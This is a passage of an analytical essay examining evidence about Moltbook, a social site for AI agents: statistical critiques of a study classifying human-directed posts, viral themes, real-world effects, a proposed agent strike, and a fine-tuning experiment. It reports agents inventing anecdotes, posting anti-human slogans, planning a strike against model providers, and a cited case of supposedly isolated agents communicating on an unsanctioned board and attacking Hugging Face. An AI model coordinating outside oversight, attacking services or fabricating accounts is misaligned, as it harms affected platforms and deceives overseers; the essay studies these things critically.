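The volume of posts supports this argument less strongly than their speed. Tunguz found that activity grew from 42 posts a day to 36,905 within 72 hours, but 17,000 owners could have produced that many by writing two or three posts each. To comment as quickly as the first commenters that Holtz timed, people would have had to watch the site constantly and type very fast. Some accounts also posted for weeks at a pace that a person could hardly sustain. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one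 every three and a half minutes, day and night.

Speed is only evidence of automation, though, because a simple script can paste the same text all day without a language model. When Alexander experimented with his own agent, its comments were much like everyone else's, which shows that an ordinary agent could produce typical Moltbook material without its owner dictating the words. He tested only one agent, however, and judged the similarity himself.

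He also considered whether Schlicht had set an AI to create the stream of amusing submolts. He decided the agents were probably real, because the submolts' welcome posts mostly came from different, ordinary-looking accounts. But he could check only submolts that had a welcome post. Most submolts created in January seem to have had no posts at all, and one program could have made many of these empty ones.

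None of this evidence shows who chose the subjects. If an owner tells an agent to start a religion, the agent still writes the scripture itself, at machine speed and in the same style as everything else on the site. Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate those prompted by owners from those agents made on their own. Alexander believed that owners' instructions varied widely and warned that "any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated".

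## Measuring human direction from the timing of posts

Li tried to identify which agents people were directing by measuring how evenly each agent spaced its posts. In the first version of the study, dated 7 February, Li concluded that the stories about conscious, religious and hostile agents were "overwhelmingly human-driven", and kept that conclusion in a later version covering posts up to 10 February. The timing data don't support such a strong conclusion, because agents can post at irregular times without anyone prompting them, and the result of the method's main test may be an artifact of the test itself.

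### From the heartbeat to a number

In January, Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would therefore post at fairly even intervals, and that an owner asking for posts whenever an idea came up would make the intervals less even.

Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

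The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean, and dividing by the mean puts frequent and infrequent posters on the same scale. Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours, so both have a mean gap of four hours. If one agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours and the other's are 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours, their CoVs are 0.18 and 1.16 respectively.

Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous. Li excluded comments, since an agent may comment at any moment in response to someone else, and gaps of less than a second, which probably came from duplicate submissions. The later version of the paper required at least five posts per agent, and 9,838 of 55,932 accounts qualified.

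| CoV | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous (very regular) | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3–0.5 | Autonomous (regular) | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0–2.0 | Human-influenced (irregular) | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced (very irregular) | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Altogether, Li classed 15.3% of these agents as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. These are shares of agents, not of posts. Each agent gets one label for all its posts, even if its owner ordered only three of twenty.

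The remaining 82.4% of accounts had posted too little to classify. In Price and colleagues' sample, the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was 2.48 minutes, too short to show a rhythm of several hours.

### How an unprompted agent can look human

The heartbeat determines when an agent wakes, but the CoV measures when it posts. An agent can visit, read a few threads and leave without writing anything. Suppose it visits exactly every four hours and has the same probability p of posting each time. The number of visits from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1−p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives:

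CoV = √(1−p)

The CoV depends only on the chance that an agent posts at each visit, because the time between visits cancels out. An agent that posts at every visit has a CoV of 0, while one that posts at one visit in four has a CoV of 0.87, even without any intervention from its owner. To fall below 0.5, an agent has to post at more than three-quarters of its visits. Many ordinary agents should therefore fall into the ambiguous group.

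This model never gives a true CoV above 1, so it can't explain the human-influenced group by itself. Changes of schedule can. None of the agents in this table receives a single request from its owner:

| When the agent posts | CoV | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| At every four-hourly visit | 0 | Autonomous |
| At one four-hourly visit in four, at random | 0.87 | Ambiguous |
| Every four hours for two days, then every 30 minutes for two days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
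| Every four hours, with one interruption of 44 hours in 20 gaps | 1.45 | Human-influenced |
| Every 30 minutes from 09:00 to 21:30, with nothing overnight | 2.29 | Human-influenced |

The third row shows what Moltbook told agents to do on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data, when it shortened the wait between visits. An agent that followed the old and new instructions perfectly could look human-influenced just because it switched from one to the other.

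The fourth row matters because Moltbook went offline for a security repair that lasted 44 hours by Li's count. Nineteen gaps of four hours and one of 44 have a mean of six hours and a standard deviation of 8.7. In the methods, Li describes removing very short gaps but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown therefore probably has one very long gap in its record, and that gap alone could move a regular agent from one end of the scale to the other.

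As for the last row, a later version of OpenClaw's documentation describes a setting that restricts heartbeats to chosen hours, such as 09:00 to 22:00. An owner closing the laptop at night would have the same effect. According to the documentation, timing can also be uneven because OpenClaw postpones a heartbeat if the agent is busy, and a finished background task can wake the agent early.

Missing data can also make an agent look irregular, because a lost post merges two short gaps into a longer one. Li describes the collection of 226,938 posts as exhaustive, but Brach and colleagues list another data set with 760,000 posts from almost the same dates. Feng and colleagues found 356,389 token-minting posts on 9 February alone, more than Li's entire collection. If Li's crawler had collected a random 30% of a perfectly regular agent's posts, the formula above would give that agent a CoV of 0.84.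 Most of the missing posts were probably token-minting posts, though, so most agents that weren't minting would have lost a far smaller share.

### Regularity by luck

Small samples cause the opposite error. If someone posts at random moments, the true CoV is 1, but a short record can look regular by chance. With three posts, which give only two gaps, the measured CoV falls below 0.5 in 35% to 50% of cases, depending on which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation the researcher uses. With five posts, the range is 13% to 20%.

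The first version of Li's study included agents with as few as three posts. It classed 26.5% of 7,807 agents as autonomous, 36.8% as human-influenced and 36.7% as ambiguous. In the later version, the autonomous share was 11.2 percentage points lower. The extra days of data seem to have had little net effect, since in Li's breakdown following the early agents for longer lowered the share by 4.7 points and the arrival of new agents raised it by 4.6. Most of the drop presumably came from raising the minimum to five posts, which would mean that many agents in the first version were classed as autonomous by chance.

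The results also depend heavily on the dates. When Li applied the same thresholds to separate four-day periods, the autonomous share was 9.2% for 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% for 3 to 6 February and 39.3% for 7 to 10 February. Li attributes the rise to automatic agents resuming before people did. But the last two periods began after the restart, so their gaps between posts don't include the shutdown. Dividing the data also leaves fewer posts per agent. Both would make agents look more regular even if their behavior hadn't changed.

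### Regular posts that people arranged

A low CoV doesn't show that the agent chose what to write. Researchers quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, point out that an owner can give an OpenClaw agent the exact wording of a post and easily automate the schedule. They describe activity on Moltbook as "fully consistent with human-controlled automation behind agent identities". An agent that posted an advertisement every four hours would have a CoV near zero, and Li would count it as autonomous.

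Li's results contain signs of this. One of the more regular groups of posts, with an autonomous share of 64%, was about minting the CLAW token. Minting uses fixed commands, so an owner who wants tokens has an obvious reason to run the commands on a timer.

The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, compared with 5.0 for the human-influenced group. An agent that waits four hours between visits can make at most six visits a day. Some of the autonomous agents may have posted more than once per visit or joined after the wait became shorter, and a daily rate is easy to overstate for an account that lasted only a few hours. Even so, it seems unlikely that most of them followed the four-hour schedule the method depends on.

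*Form Without Function* uses the same statistic to reach the opposite conclusion. It examined the 100 most active agents that were still present near the end of its forty-day study period, and 99 of them had irregular timing, defined as a CoV of 0.7 or more. It takes this as a sign of automation. The median gap between actions was under four minutes for almost all of them, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person could type. These figures include comments, so they don't directly contradict Li's, but they show why a high CoV is ambiguous. A burst of activity followed by a long silence produces a high CoV whether an owner or a script started the burst.

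For example, Li's data include 118 identical posts containing the slogan "AI Agents United - No more humans", all of which Li's method rated very irregular. They presumably belong to Hackerclaw's rapid flood of posts. Someone probably did start that flood, so "human-influenced" may be the right label, but the owner would have started a program once rather than prompting an agent at odd hours, as Li's explanation assumes.

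### When the supporting evidence disappeared

In the first version, Li checked the timing labels against other signs of human involvement. The share of agents whose owners had X accounts with no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular agents to 28.5% among the least regular. The average of a content score, which increased when a post looked promotional, generic or like a completed assignment, rose from 0.057 to 0.118. Li presented this agreement as strong evidence that the method was detecting something real.

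In the later version, the signals no longer agreed. Li measured the association between timing and content with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. The result was 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The association between timing and type of owner was equally weak. Li now argued that the signals captured separate aspects of human influence, so there was no reason to expect them to agree.

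That is possible, since an agent can advertise on a timer and an owner can dictate a thoughtful essay. But if agreement supported the method in the first version, from February, the lack of agreement in the second should count against it. Li acknowledges that the study has no posts whose origin is known for certain and that its validation now depends mainly on what happened when Moltbook restarted.

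### The restart as a natural experiment

Moltbook reset every agent's API key during the security repair, so agents needed new keys before they could post again. Li treated this as a natural experiment, an event that affects two groups differently without a researcher arranging it. An owner directing an agent by hand would notice the reset and replace the key quickly, while an unattended agent might not post again until its owner checked on it.

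Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, the timing measure classified 87.7% as human-influenced, compared with 36.9% overall. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance.

However, the shutdown could have made early returners look more human-influenced than the average agent, even if owners had prompted nobody. An agent that posted before the shutdown and again within six hours of the restart has a very long gap in its record, which alone can push its CoV above 1. The comparison group included agents that had left before the shutdown or joined after the restart, and these had no such gap. A fair test would calculate each agent's CoV only from its posts before the shutdown, then check whether the irregular agents came back sooner.

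The 36.9% figure is also a problem because it is almost exactly the overall human-influenced share in the first version of the study, and Li kept it in the later version, where that share is 54.8%. Using 54.8% instead shrinks the difference from 51 points to 33, assuming the early returners' share stays the same under the new rules.

Li also gives conflicting accounts of who came back first. In the restart test, human-influenced agents did. But Li also writes that the autonomous share reached 47.9% between 3 and 6 February because heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people returned. Human-influenced agents may have led for six hours before autonomous agents overtook them. That would reconcile the order, but not the claim that autonomous agents needed no reconfiguration, because the reset applied to everyone.

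Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li reports that the site went offline at about 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at about 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours, not 44. One passage in the first version gives the start date as 1 February. With the same clock times, the shutdown would then have lasted just under 44 hours, so "31 January" may be a mistake.

But neither date fits the rest of the data. Li counted 101 comments on 2 February by the four accounts that later flooded the site, and *Form Without Function* found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Moltbook couldn't have received those comments if it was offline on 2 February. It may have reopened earlier than Li believed, or only partly closed. In either case, the six hours Li examined weren't the first six after the restart, and the test doesn't measure who returned first.

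Li finished the study in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI coding tools for the data and statistics, and warned that errors might remain. Some of these problems look like the result of that haste, and a researcher with the original data could fix them. A corrected test would still not settle what an early return means, because owners who watched their agents closely would get them new keys first, whether they dictated the posts or just enjoyed reading them.

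### Tracing six viral themes

Li also searched for the origins of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each, Li looked for the earliest post or comment with certain keywords, checked the timing of posts by the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | First appearance (UTC) | First author's timing | Share before and after | Fall |
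|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | 2.53-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Very irregular | Not given | 2.48-fold |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Very irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | 2.88-fold |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Ambiguous (CoV 0.88) | 0.43% to 0.06% | 7.22-fold |
| "My human" | Not given | Too few posts to classify | 17.2% to 4.4% | 3.93-fold |
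| Secret languages | Not given | Too few posts to classify | 0.75% to 0.48% | 1.55-fold |

Li classed a theme as probably seeded by people if its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share of posts had more than halved. Five of the six themes met this rule. Li made an exception for "my human", attributing it to Moltbook's own instructions, and called secret languages mixed, which left four themes with a probable human origin. Li therefore took the same kind of fall as evidence of disrupted instructions for "my human" but of human prompting for another theme.

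Li stresses that none of the six came from a clearly autonomous agent. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the first authors had a timing label and only 15.3% of all classified agents counted as autonomous. Four classified agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time.

Knowing who wrote the first post on a theme also gives little evidence about who wrote the rest. Li found 14,783 posts and comments that matched the consciousness keywords. Even if an owner dictated the earliest one, thousands of other agents could have reached the subject through their persona files, Moltbook's suggestions or the tendencies of their models.

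The first match may not have been about conscious agents. It discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li's keywords included ordinary words such as "existence" and "awareness". The models behind these agents had been trained on enormous amounts of text and could easily write a short essay linking those three fields, though Li thought that text this sophisticated was more likely to be careful human writing than the work of "an untrained system".

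Li makes a similar argument about Crustafarianism, whose founding post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain". The absurd humour and precise numbers seemed to Li like the work of a person, but a language model could produce them just as easily. The post appeared at 20:40 UTC. According to rk, the agent founded the religion overnight, so rk must have been asleep at that time if this post was part of that night's work. It was afternoon in the Americas and evening in Europe, so the story fits best if rk lived further east or kept unusual hours.

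### Why the themes became rarer

The falls in prevalence are also hard to interpret. Any theme's share, like that of "my human", would shrink if advertisements took up more of the site, even if agents wrote about the theme as often as before. The two versions of the study suggest that something like this happened. In the first, hostility to humans fell 3.05-fold after the restart and "my human" fell 2.47-fold. In the second, which had five more days of data, the falls were 7.22-fold and 3.93-fold. Both versions cover the same restart, so the difference must come from what agents posted later.

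Li found that 474 of 629 early agents classed as autonomous (75.4%) posted nothing more in the extended period. Their usual topics would have become rarer after the restart even without any owner's involvement. A fair comparison would look at the same agents' topics before and after the shutdown.

Li's keyword search apparently missed the largest burst of hostile posts on the site. Only 0.43% of posts from before the shutdown matched the search terms for hostility to humans. Yet near-identical posts by Hackerclaw, with slogans like "No more humans", made up a tenth of Jiang and colleagues' collection from the same days. That slogan contains none of Li's search terms.

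The cryptocurrency result has the opposite problem. Li reports that the theme became less common after the restart, just as token minting was taking over Moltbook. Feng and colleagues report that minting commands made up 96.0% of all posts on 9 February. But Li searched for terms such as "crypto", "memecoin" and "$CLAW", which don't appear in a typical minting command. The reported fall probably reflects the search terms more than agents' interest in money.

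### What the half-lives measure

Li also claims that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to each other. The estimated half-life is 0.65 replies in the paper's first version. In the later version, it is 0.58 for threads started by human-influenced agents and 0.72 for threads started by autonomous ones. These figures are fits to the number of words in posts and comments, so they don't measure how long an owner's idea survives in a conversation.

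Li took 267 threads that reached at least a second level of replies and averaged the lengths at each level. Posts by human-influenced agents had 119 words on average, comments at the first level had 65 and comments at the second had 16. Li then fitted a curve:

length = a × e^(−λ × depth) + c

Here c is a minimum length that the replies approach, and a is how far the original post exceeds it. That excess halves every ln 2 ÷ λ replies, which is the half-life. Li found λ to be 1.19 for human-influenced threads and 0.97 for autonomous ones.

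The averages don't follow such a curve. With a half-life of 0.58, the excess should shrink by about 70% at the first step and by a much smaller amount at the second. The averages actually fell by 54 words and then 49, which is nearly a straight line. In the autonomous threads, the averages were 67, 68 and 38 words. These can't fit any curve that falls fastest at the start, because comments at the first level were slightly longer than the posts.

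Even a better fit wouldn't show that an owner's influence fades. Comments are usually shorter than posts, on Reddit as well as on Moltbook, and a ten-word comment can still follow an owner's idea exactly. Measuring fading influence would require checking whether replies kept to the subject or opinion the owner introduced.

The same comparison also produced opposite results in the two versions. In the first, autonomous agents' threads averaged more comments than human-influenced threads (24.8 against 21.8), and Li suggested that agents preferred posts by other autonomous agents. In the later version, human-influenced threads averaged more (24.3 against 14.7), and Li suggested that people had written their posts to attract replies. Because the result reversed when the sample and the minimum number of posts changed, it is not good evidence for either explanation.

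### The daily cycle

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied 137,485 Moltbook posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents from 28 January to 5 February, and found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Agents don't sleep, so a site full of unattended agents might be equally busy at all hours. Zhang, Mei and colleagues call the peak "indirect evidence" that owners ran most agents interactively instead of leaving them to work in the background. Brach and colleagues repeat this interpretation without testing it further.

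The daily cycle suggests that people's routines affected when agents were active, but not that people prompted most of the posts. Owners may have switched their computers off at night or limited heartbeats to the daytime. They also had to start the joining process, mostly while awake. Since many accounts were active only briefly after joining, the site would have been busier during the day even if agents had chosen every word themselves.

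The speed of the comments suggests automation. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median time to a first comment was 16 seconds, and 90.3% of posts that received a reply had one within a minute.

Price and colleagues found a similar concentration, with 54.8% of posts falling in the six busiest hours of the day, compared with 25% if posts were spread evenly. (The match with Li's 54.8% is a coincidence.) But they had only 20,040 posts, from a period of very rapid growth, and a few floods of posts could have created much of that peak. Counting each agent at most once an hour and comparing its active hours with its owner's time zone would separate daily routines from spam much better.

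Zhang and colleagues also looked for agents that might share an owner. They found 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of the total, with similar names, duplicate posts or overlapping periods of activity. The largest operation published the same token-minting command 2,411 times under 136 names, which is strong evidence of central control.

Names alone are weaker evidence. Li grouped agents whose names matched after removing numbers and common endings, and 31.0% of the early agents belonged to a group of three or more. One group contained 125 agents called some version of "Gpt", a name that unrelated owners could easily have chosen. Even shared ownership wouldn't show that a human was steering the agents, since one person could run ten agents without directing any of them.

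### What range the evidence supports

The Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), which studies manipulation on social media, was much more cautious than Li. Li reports that it examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged the line between human and AI authorship to be "fundamentally ambiguous". People could influence posts in several ways that the site could not prevent. Li objected that the institute should have tried to solve this difficulty instead of treating it as a conclusion.

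Li was right to attempt a measurement, but NCRI's judgement has held up better so far. If we accept all of Li's labels, 5,387 of the 55,932 accounts were human-influenced and 1,510 were autonomous. The other 49,035 were ambiguous or had too few posts to label, so the human-influenced share of all accounts could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.3%. Even this range isn't firm, because an unattended agent can post irregularly and an owner can schedule posts at regular times.

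Owners clearly arranged some of the most famous posts and several large spam campaigns, but many ordinary comments appeared too quickly and in too great a volume for a person to have prompted each one. The timing data are compatible with owners directing anything from a small minority of posts to a large majority. They also can't detect weaker kinds of steering, such as a persona or a standing instruction to go viral, because an agent steered that way can still post on its heartbeat.

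Measuring human direction more accurately would require records from the owners' computers. OpenClaw marks heartbeat runs internally, and its session transcripts can show whether a post followed a scheduled message or a request from the owner. If a few hundred owners shared those transcripts, researchers could label individual posts and check how often classifications based on the coefficient of variation (CoV) were correct.

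## Whether the posts had causes or effects outside the site

Even with a complete record of owners' instructions, readers could not tell whether the agents meant what they wrote. After the first weekend, Alexander proposed in Astral Codex Ten that people set aside the question of consciousness, which may never be answered. He suggested they check instead whether a post reports something that really happened to the agent and whether it changes what agents later do elsewhere.

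### Causes, effects and a barbarian warlord

Alexander gives the example of an agent that complains about having to build a cryptocurrency website. The complaint has a real cause if the agent is building one. The link is stronger if the agent complains more when the code is full of bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements.

Even the claim that an agent "hates" something can be partly tested. Suppose the owner next tells the agent to make money, and suggests either another cryptocurrency site or an online shop. Alexander thinks that if the agent's earlier frustration makes it more likely to choose the shop, "annoyed" is a natural description of its state, whether or not it feels anything.

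As an example of a real effect, he imagines that one of Moltbook's religions forbids using tools on the Sabbath, and programmers who sent their agents to the site as a joke find their projects held up one day a week.

Role-played behaviour can have the same consequences as real behaviour, so the distinction between them partly breaks down. Alexander describes someone who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde, pillages the local bank and overthrows the mayor. By then it hardly matters whether he is still acting. According to simulator theory, which Alexander credits to the pseudonymous researcher Janus, a language model is always playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. Even on this view, a program that the model writes in character can still work.

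An agent's performance on Moltbook could also have become a lasting habit. For example, an agent might have written that it hated cryptocurrency sites only because complaints suit a Reddit-like forum. If the agent then saved that remark in MEMORY.md, it might well have acted on the remark later.

The test's main weakness is that it doesn't separate the agent's behaviour from the owner's. Alexander himself notes that if an owner tells an agent to organise a strike, the result is "just order execution", but the strike could still have real effects. If the fair's organisers had paid the barbarian to rob the bank, the money would still be gone, but the robbery would mostly be evidence about the organisers. A post that passes the test therefore matters to the people it affects, but it is good evidence about agents only if the agent would have done much the same with a neutral prompt, such as "go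 on Moltbook and have a good time".

The test also can't reassure anyone who worries that agents might suffer, since suffering could leave no outward trace.

### Emma's memory and other stories

The best-documented story in Astral Codex Ten came from an agent called Emma, which posted in "blesstheirhearts" about an experience with its owner the previous year. Alexander was sceptical because he understood that the software had come out only at the very end of December. Other agents also doubted the story, and Emma answered that its owner had written about the event on r/ClaudeAI, a Reddit community for users of Anthropic's models. Alexander found the comment, which was eight months old and gave the assistant's name as Emma.

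The comment is about six months older than the first version of OpenClaw, so no OpenClaw agent could have been running when the event happened. Alexander guessed that Emma had once run on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He could not explain how Emma "remembered" the event, and wondered whether the owner had suggested the post. The owner might also have copied old notes into the new agent's files, or the agent might have found the comment online.

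In all these cases the story has a cause outside Moltbook, and a person had told it long before it could attract attention there. But the immediate cause of each post was probably a written record. Whether the event happened to the agent that posted about it depends on whether an assistant that inherits a name and some notes from an earlier one counts as the same assistant.

Other stories had no such basis. N8 Programs, an X user whose agent ran on the Chinese model GLM-4.7-flash, found that the agent had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never took place. The owner was in a good position to know about this conversation, but was only guessing in saying that 90% of the anecdotes on Moltbook were invented. Moltbook suggested that agents write about helping their owners, which may have encouraged such inventions, since an agent that had done nothing that day could still make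 up a suitable story.

Alexander at first took another story as a good example of Moltbook being useful. An agent thanked a second agent for a workflow that had improved its work, and wrote that it "used to spend weeks debating the 'right' architecture" for software. He then realised that no AI could spend weeks thinking about architecture, and that these agents had existed for only a few weeks anyway.

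The second objection is slightly too strong. Steinberger had published the first version ten weeks earlier, so a very early adopter's agent could have discussed a design with its owner on and off for weeks. Still, the line sounds much more like a human programmer's confession. The agent may have adopted the workflow, but given that detail, its claim alone isn't enough evidence. To check, someone would have to compare the agent's work before and after it read the post.

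Other checks had mixed results. Alexander confirmed that one agent had described a real tweet. When someone asked another agent's owner whether its story was true, the owner replied, "We don't talk about it". An agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned against agents that upvoted posts automatically, but the posts Alexander saw seemed to have only one or two upvotes each, and he suspected the agent was imagining the problem. He could be most confident about his own agent's comment, because he had assigned the debugging work behind it.

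These are a few cases that one reader found interesting, so they can't show what share of Moltbook's anecdotes was true. They do show that agents posted both true and false anecdotes, and that it was hard to tell them apart from the text alone.

### Memory tools, new websites and a one-dollar review

Memory was the subject most likely to produce effects outside the site. 10a Labs sorted 4,943 posts made up to 13 February, each with more than 50 comments, and found that the largest topic was memory and context management, with 294 posts. Some agents proposed technical solutions in the comments. Alexander wrote that if agents turned such ideas into software that other people's agents could use, it would be "a profound example of a real effect".

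He was describing a possibility, though, and there is little sign that it happened. 10a Labs write that the tools agents exchanged "may influence real-world systems", but they studied posts, which don't show what an agent later installed or used. The closest case is Claude Connect, an app that may have changed what Eudaemon_0 remembered, but the agent's owner had made the app.

Agents had many opportunities to find new tools. *Form Without Function* extracted 971,325 links from posts and comments, and 48.4% of them led to a single address, clawhub.ai. ClawHub is a public directory of skills for OpenClaw, so a link to it could lead an agent to install something that changed its ordinary work. The paper instead counts ClawHub as Moltbook's own infrastructure and concludes that the site linked mostly to itself. Most of the links were probably spam, since 80.2% of all links were in comments and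 followed a pattern typical of automatic posting. The paper has no figures on how many agents installed anything.

The new websites are easier to verify. Besides AgentChan, they included MoltCities, which imitated the personal homepages of the 1990s, and ClawTasks, where agents could hire one another for odd jobs. People and agents had built them within days of Moltbook's launch, and every one Alexander had seen seemed to involve a person. An owner who had read about Moltbook could have had the idea and asked an agent to write the code. The sites would then be effects of Moltbook's fame, and the agents' posts might have played no part. Some attracted no users. Alexander found no agents or people using one marketplace where agents were supposed to hire people for small tasks such as solving CAPTCHAs.

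A much smaller project did better. One agent offered other agents $1 in cryptocurrency to review its owner's product and post about it. At least one agent seems to have done so and received the money, and Alexander was willing to believe that it had needed no human help. If so, the post had a real effect, because it led another agent to do paid work. The task was short and had a clear end, so an agent could probably finish it without remembering it the next day. It was also an advertisement for a person's product, so it is weak evidence of what agents would do for their own reasons.

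Another small effect involved the Indonesian agent that reminded a family to pray. Its owner, Ainun Najib, tweeted that it had met another Indonesian's agent on Moltbook and made an introduction. This is only an owner's report, but making introductions is close to the use Meta presumably had in mind when it bought the site.

*Form Without Function* also looked for effects on cryptocurrency payments. Moltbook's posts and comments contained 12,470 different Ethereum addresses, of which 3,529 had a record of transactions. In several of the cases the researchers sampled, the transaction happened well before the post, so the post can't have caused it. An agent or its owner may have made the trade first and then posted to report it.

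### The strike planned for 1 March

DialecticalBot's attempts to interest other agents in Marxism led to a discussion of whether agents could strike. Agents depend entirely on their owners, who can switch them off, so an agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed a strike against the companies that sell access to language models. Agents would use open-source models instead for 24 hours.

The organisers provisionally chose 1 March for the strike. When Alexander described the plan on 2 February, only DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd had offered to join. Eudaemon_0 was following the discussion but had not committed. An accidental outage encouraged all three because it showed them what a stoppage might look like. Alexander wrote that even a small strike would make him more inclined to consider Moltbook "real" in an interesting sense.

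The talk of labour rights spread beyond the site. On a web page last updated on 31 January, the Moltbook Workers Union (2026) demanded one compliment per completed task, eight-hour rest periods and extra recognition for any bot that had to read Twitter. It also asked for 24 hours' notice before an owner wiped an agent's conversation history. The page reads like a joke, and either a person or an agent could have written it.

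There is no good evidence that the strike took place. *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, an essay by lambpetros on Meta's purchase, lists "staged a labor strike" among the things the agents had done, but gives no date or details. The phrase could easily refer to the plan. *Form Without Function* covers 1 March and reports no strike.

The paper attributes the 48% fall in posts around that time to Moltbook's rewritten checklist. The timing also doesn't fit the strike as a cause, because the paper appears to compare activity before and after 5 March, which would put the day of the strike in the busier period. And the strikers had planned to change models, which wouldn't have stopped them from posting.

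Moltbook's data can't rule out a strike, because three agents could have switched models for a day without leaving any trace on the site. Only their owners' records would show it. But the plan much more likely lapsed, like most others on Moltbook.

### Four hours, 27 hours and the missing reminder

Alexander found the agents "much better at founding things than continuing them". He blamed their time horizon, the length of task a model can handle. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about four hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person that long. A person could invent a religion and write its manifesto in four hours, but not build a lasting church. Alexander asked how agents with this limit could organise a strike a month ahead.

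The limit has since risen considerably. METR, an organisation that measures time horizons, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Alexander had expected horizons to double every five months, which would have given about 15 hours by then. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough.

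However, a longer horizon might not have saved the strike. The horizon measures how difficult a task models can complete, mostly in software, and an agent needs little ability to remember a date. It could have written "1 March: switch models" in HEARTBEAT.md, and OpenClaw would have directed it back to that file every half hour. The agent might still have needed its owner's help to switch.

The agents seem to have had no reason to write the reminder. Offering to help was a natural way to continue the thread, and nothing in an agent's usual instructions required it to follow up. Brach and colleagues similarly found little evidence of "durable social commitments" in their data. A more capable model could carry out a much longer project for its owner and still drop one it had only agreed to in a comment. The two religions that lasted fit this explanation if, as Alexander suspected, the agents'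 owners had stepped in or given them a standing prompt to keep going.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That coordination had serious effects outside the board, whereas the only known result of Moltbook's strike plan was two offers to take part.

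### Training a model on Moltbook

Posts could also affect AI systems that never visited the site, if developers used the posts as training data. Brach and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which means they continued its training on the titles and contents of their 232,000 Moltbook posts. They did this at three strengths. The stronger versions used more added parameters and were trained on the posts two or three times instead of once.

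As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the same number of Reddit posts. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. In the version shown here, the model picks the one true answer from several options, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. The original model scored 0.366.

| Strength of training | Score after Moltbook | Score after Reddit |
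|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.231 | 0.209 |
| Medium | 0.212 | 0.213 |
| High | 0.187 | 0.214 |

The experiment doesn't show that agent authorship caused the decline in truthfulness. The score fell from 0.366 to 0.187 with agents' posts, but Reddit posts, used as the control, lowered it nearly as much at the highest strength and slightly more at the lowest. The largest gap in Reddit's favour is about 22 of the test's 817 questions, which could plausibly be due to chance.

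Brach and colleagues also looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow material makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rate the answers for alignment on a scale up to 100. The original model scored 93.1. The versions trained on Moltbook scored 90.6, 80.0 and 92.5 at low, medium and high training strength, and those trained on Reddit scored 92.5, 75.0 and 86.9. The most heavily trained Moltbook model did almost as well as the original, although the paper describes a consistent decline. The lowest score came after training on Reddit, and the margins of error at medium strength were more than 15 points either way.

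The researchers attribute the loss of truthfulness to social media text in general. That is plausible, but they did not compare it with news or encyclopedia articles, so fine-tuning this model on almost any large collection of raw text might have had a similar effect. Chatbots may also have written some of the Reddit posts, and the researchers call Reddit's users only "assumed-to-be" human. The results come from one base model and one test of truthfulness.

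The experiment also used a far higher concentration of Moltbook text than ordinary training would. The posts from the site's first twelve days contain about 23 million tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. Mixed into that much other text, the posts would probably have a much smaller effect, if any.

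## How the database was left open

At first, any visitor could read and edit the database that held Moltbook's posts, including those Brach and colleagues later used for training. The site closed the last known gap at 01:00 UTC on 1 February 2026. The fault exposed private data belonging to the agents' owners. Posts from the first days may also have been edited, or may not come from the agents named as their authors.

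### A public key without rules

A website like Moltbook has two main parts. The browser downloads and runs a program that displays the page, and a database stores the site's information in tables, where each row is one record, such as a post or an agent's account. Moltbook's database ran on Supabase, a service that lets programs request records over the web. Each request includes a key that identifies the database, so the site's program contains that key, and anyone can find it in the files their browser downloads.

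Supabase intends this key to be public, and publishing it is safe as long as the database has row-level security, a set of rules for which records each visitor may read or change. On a forum, the rules might let everyone read posts but nobody outside the company read an agent's API key.

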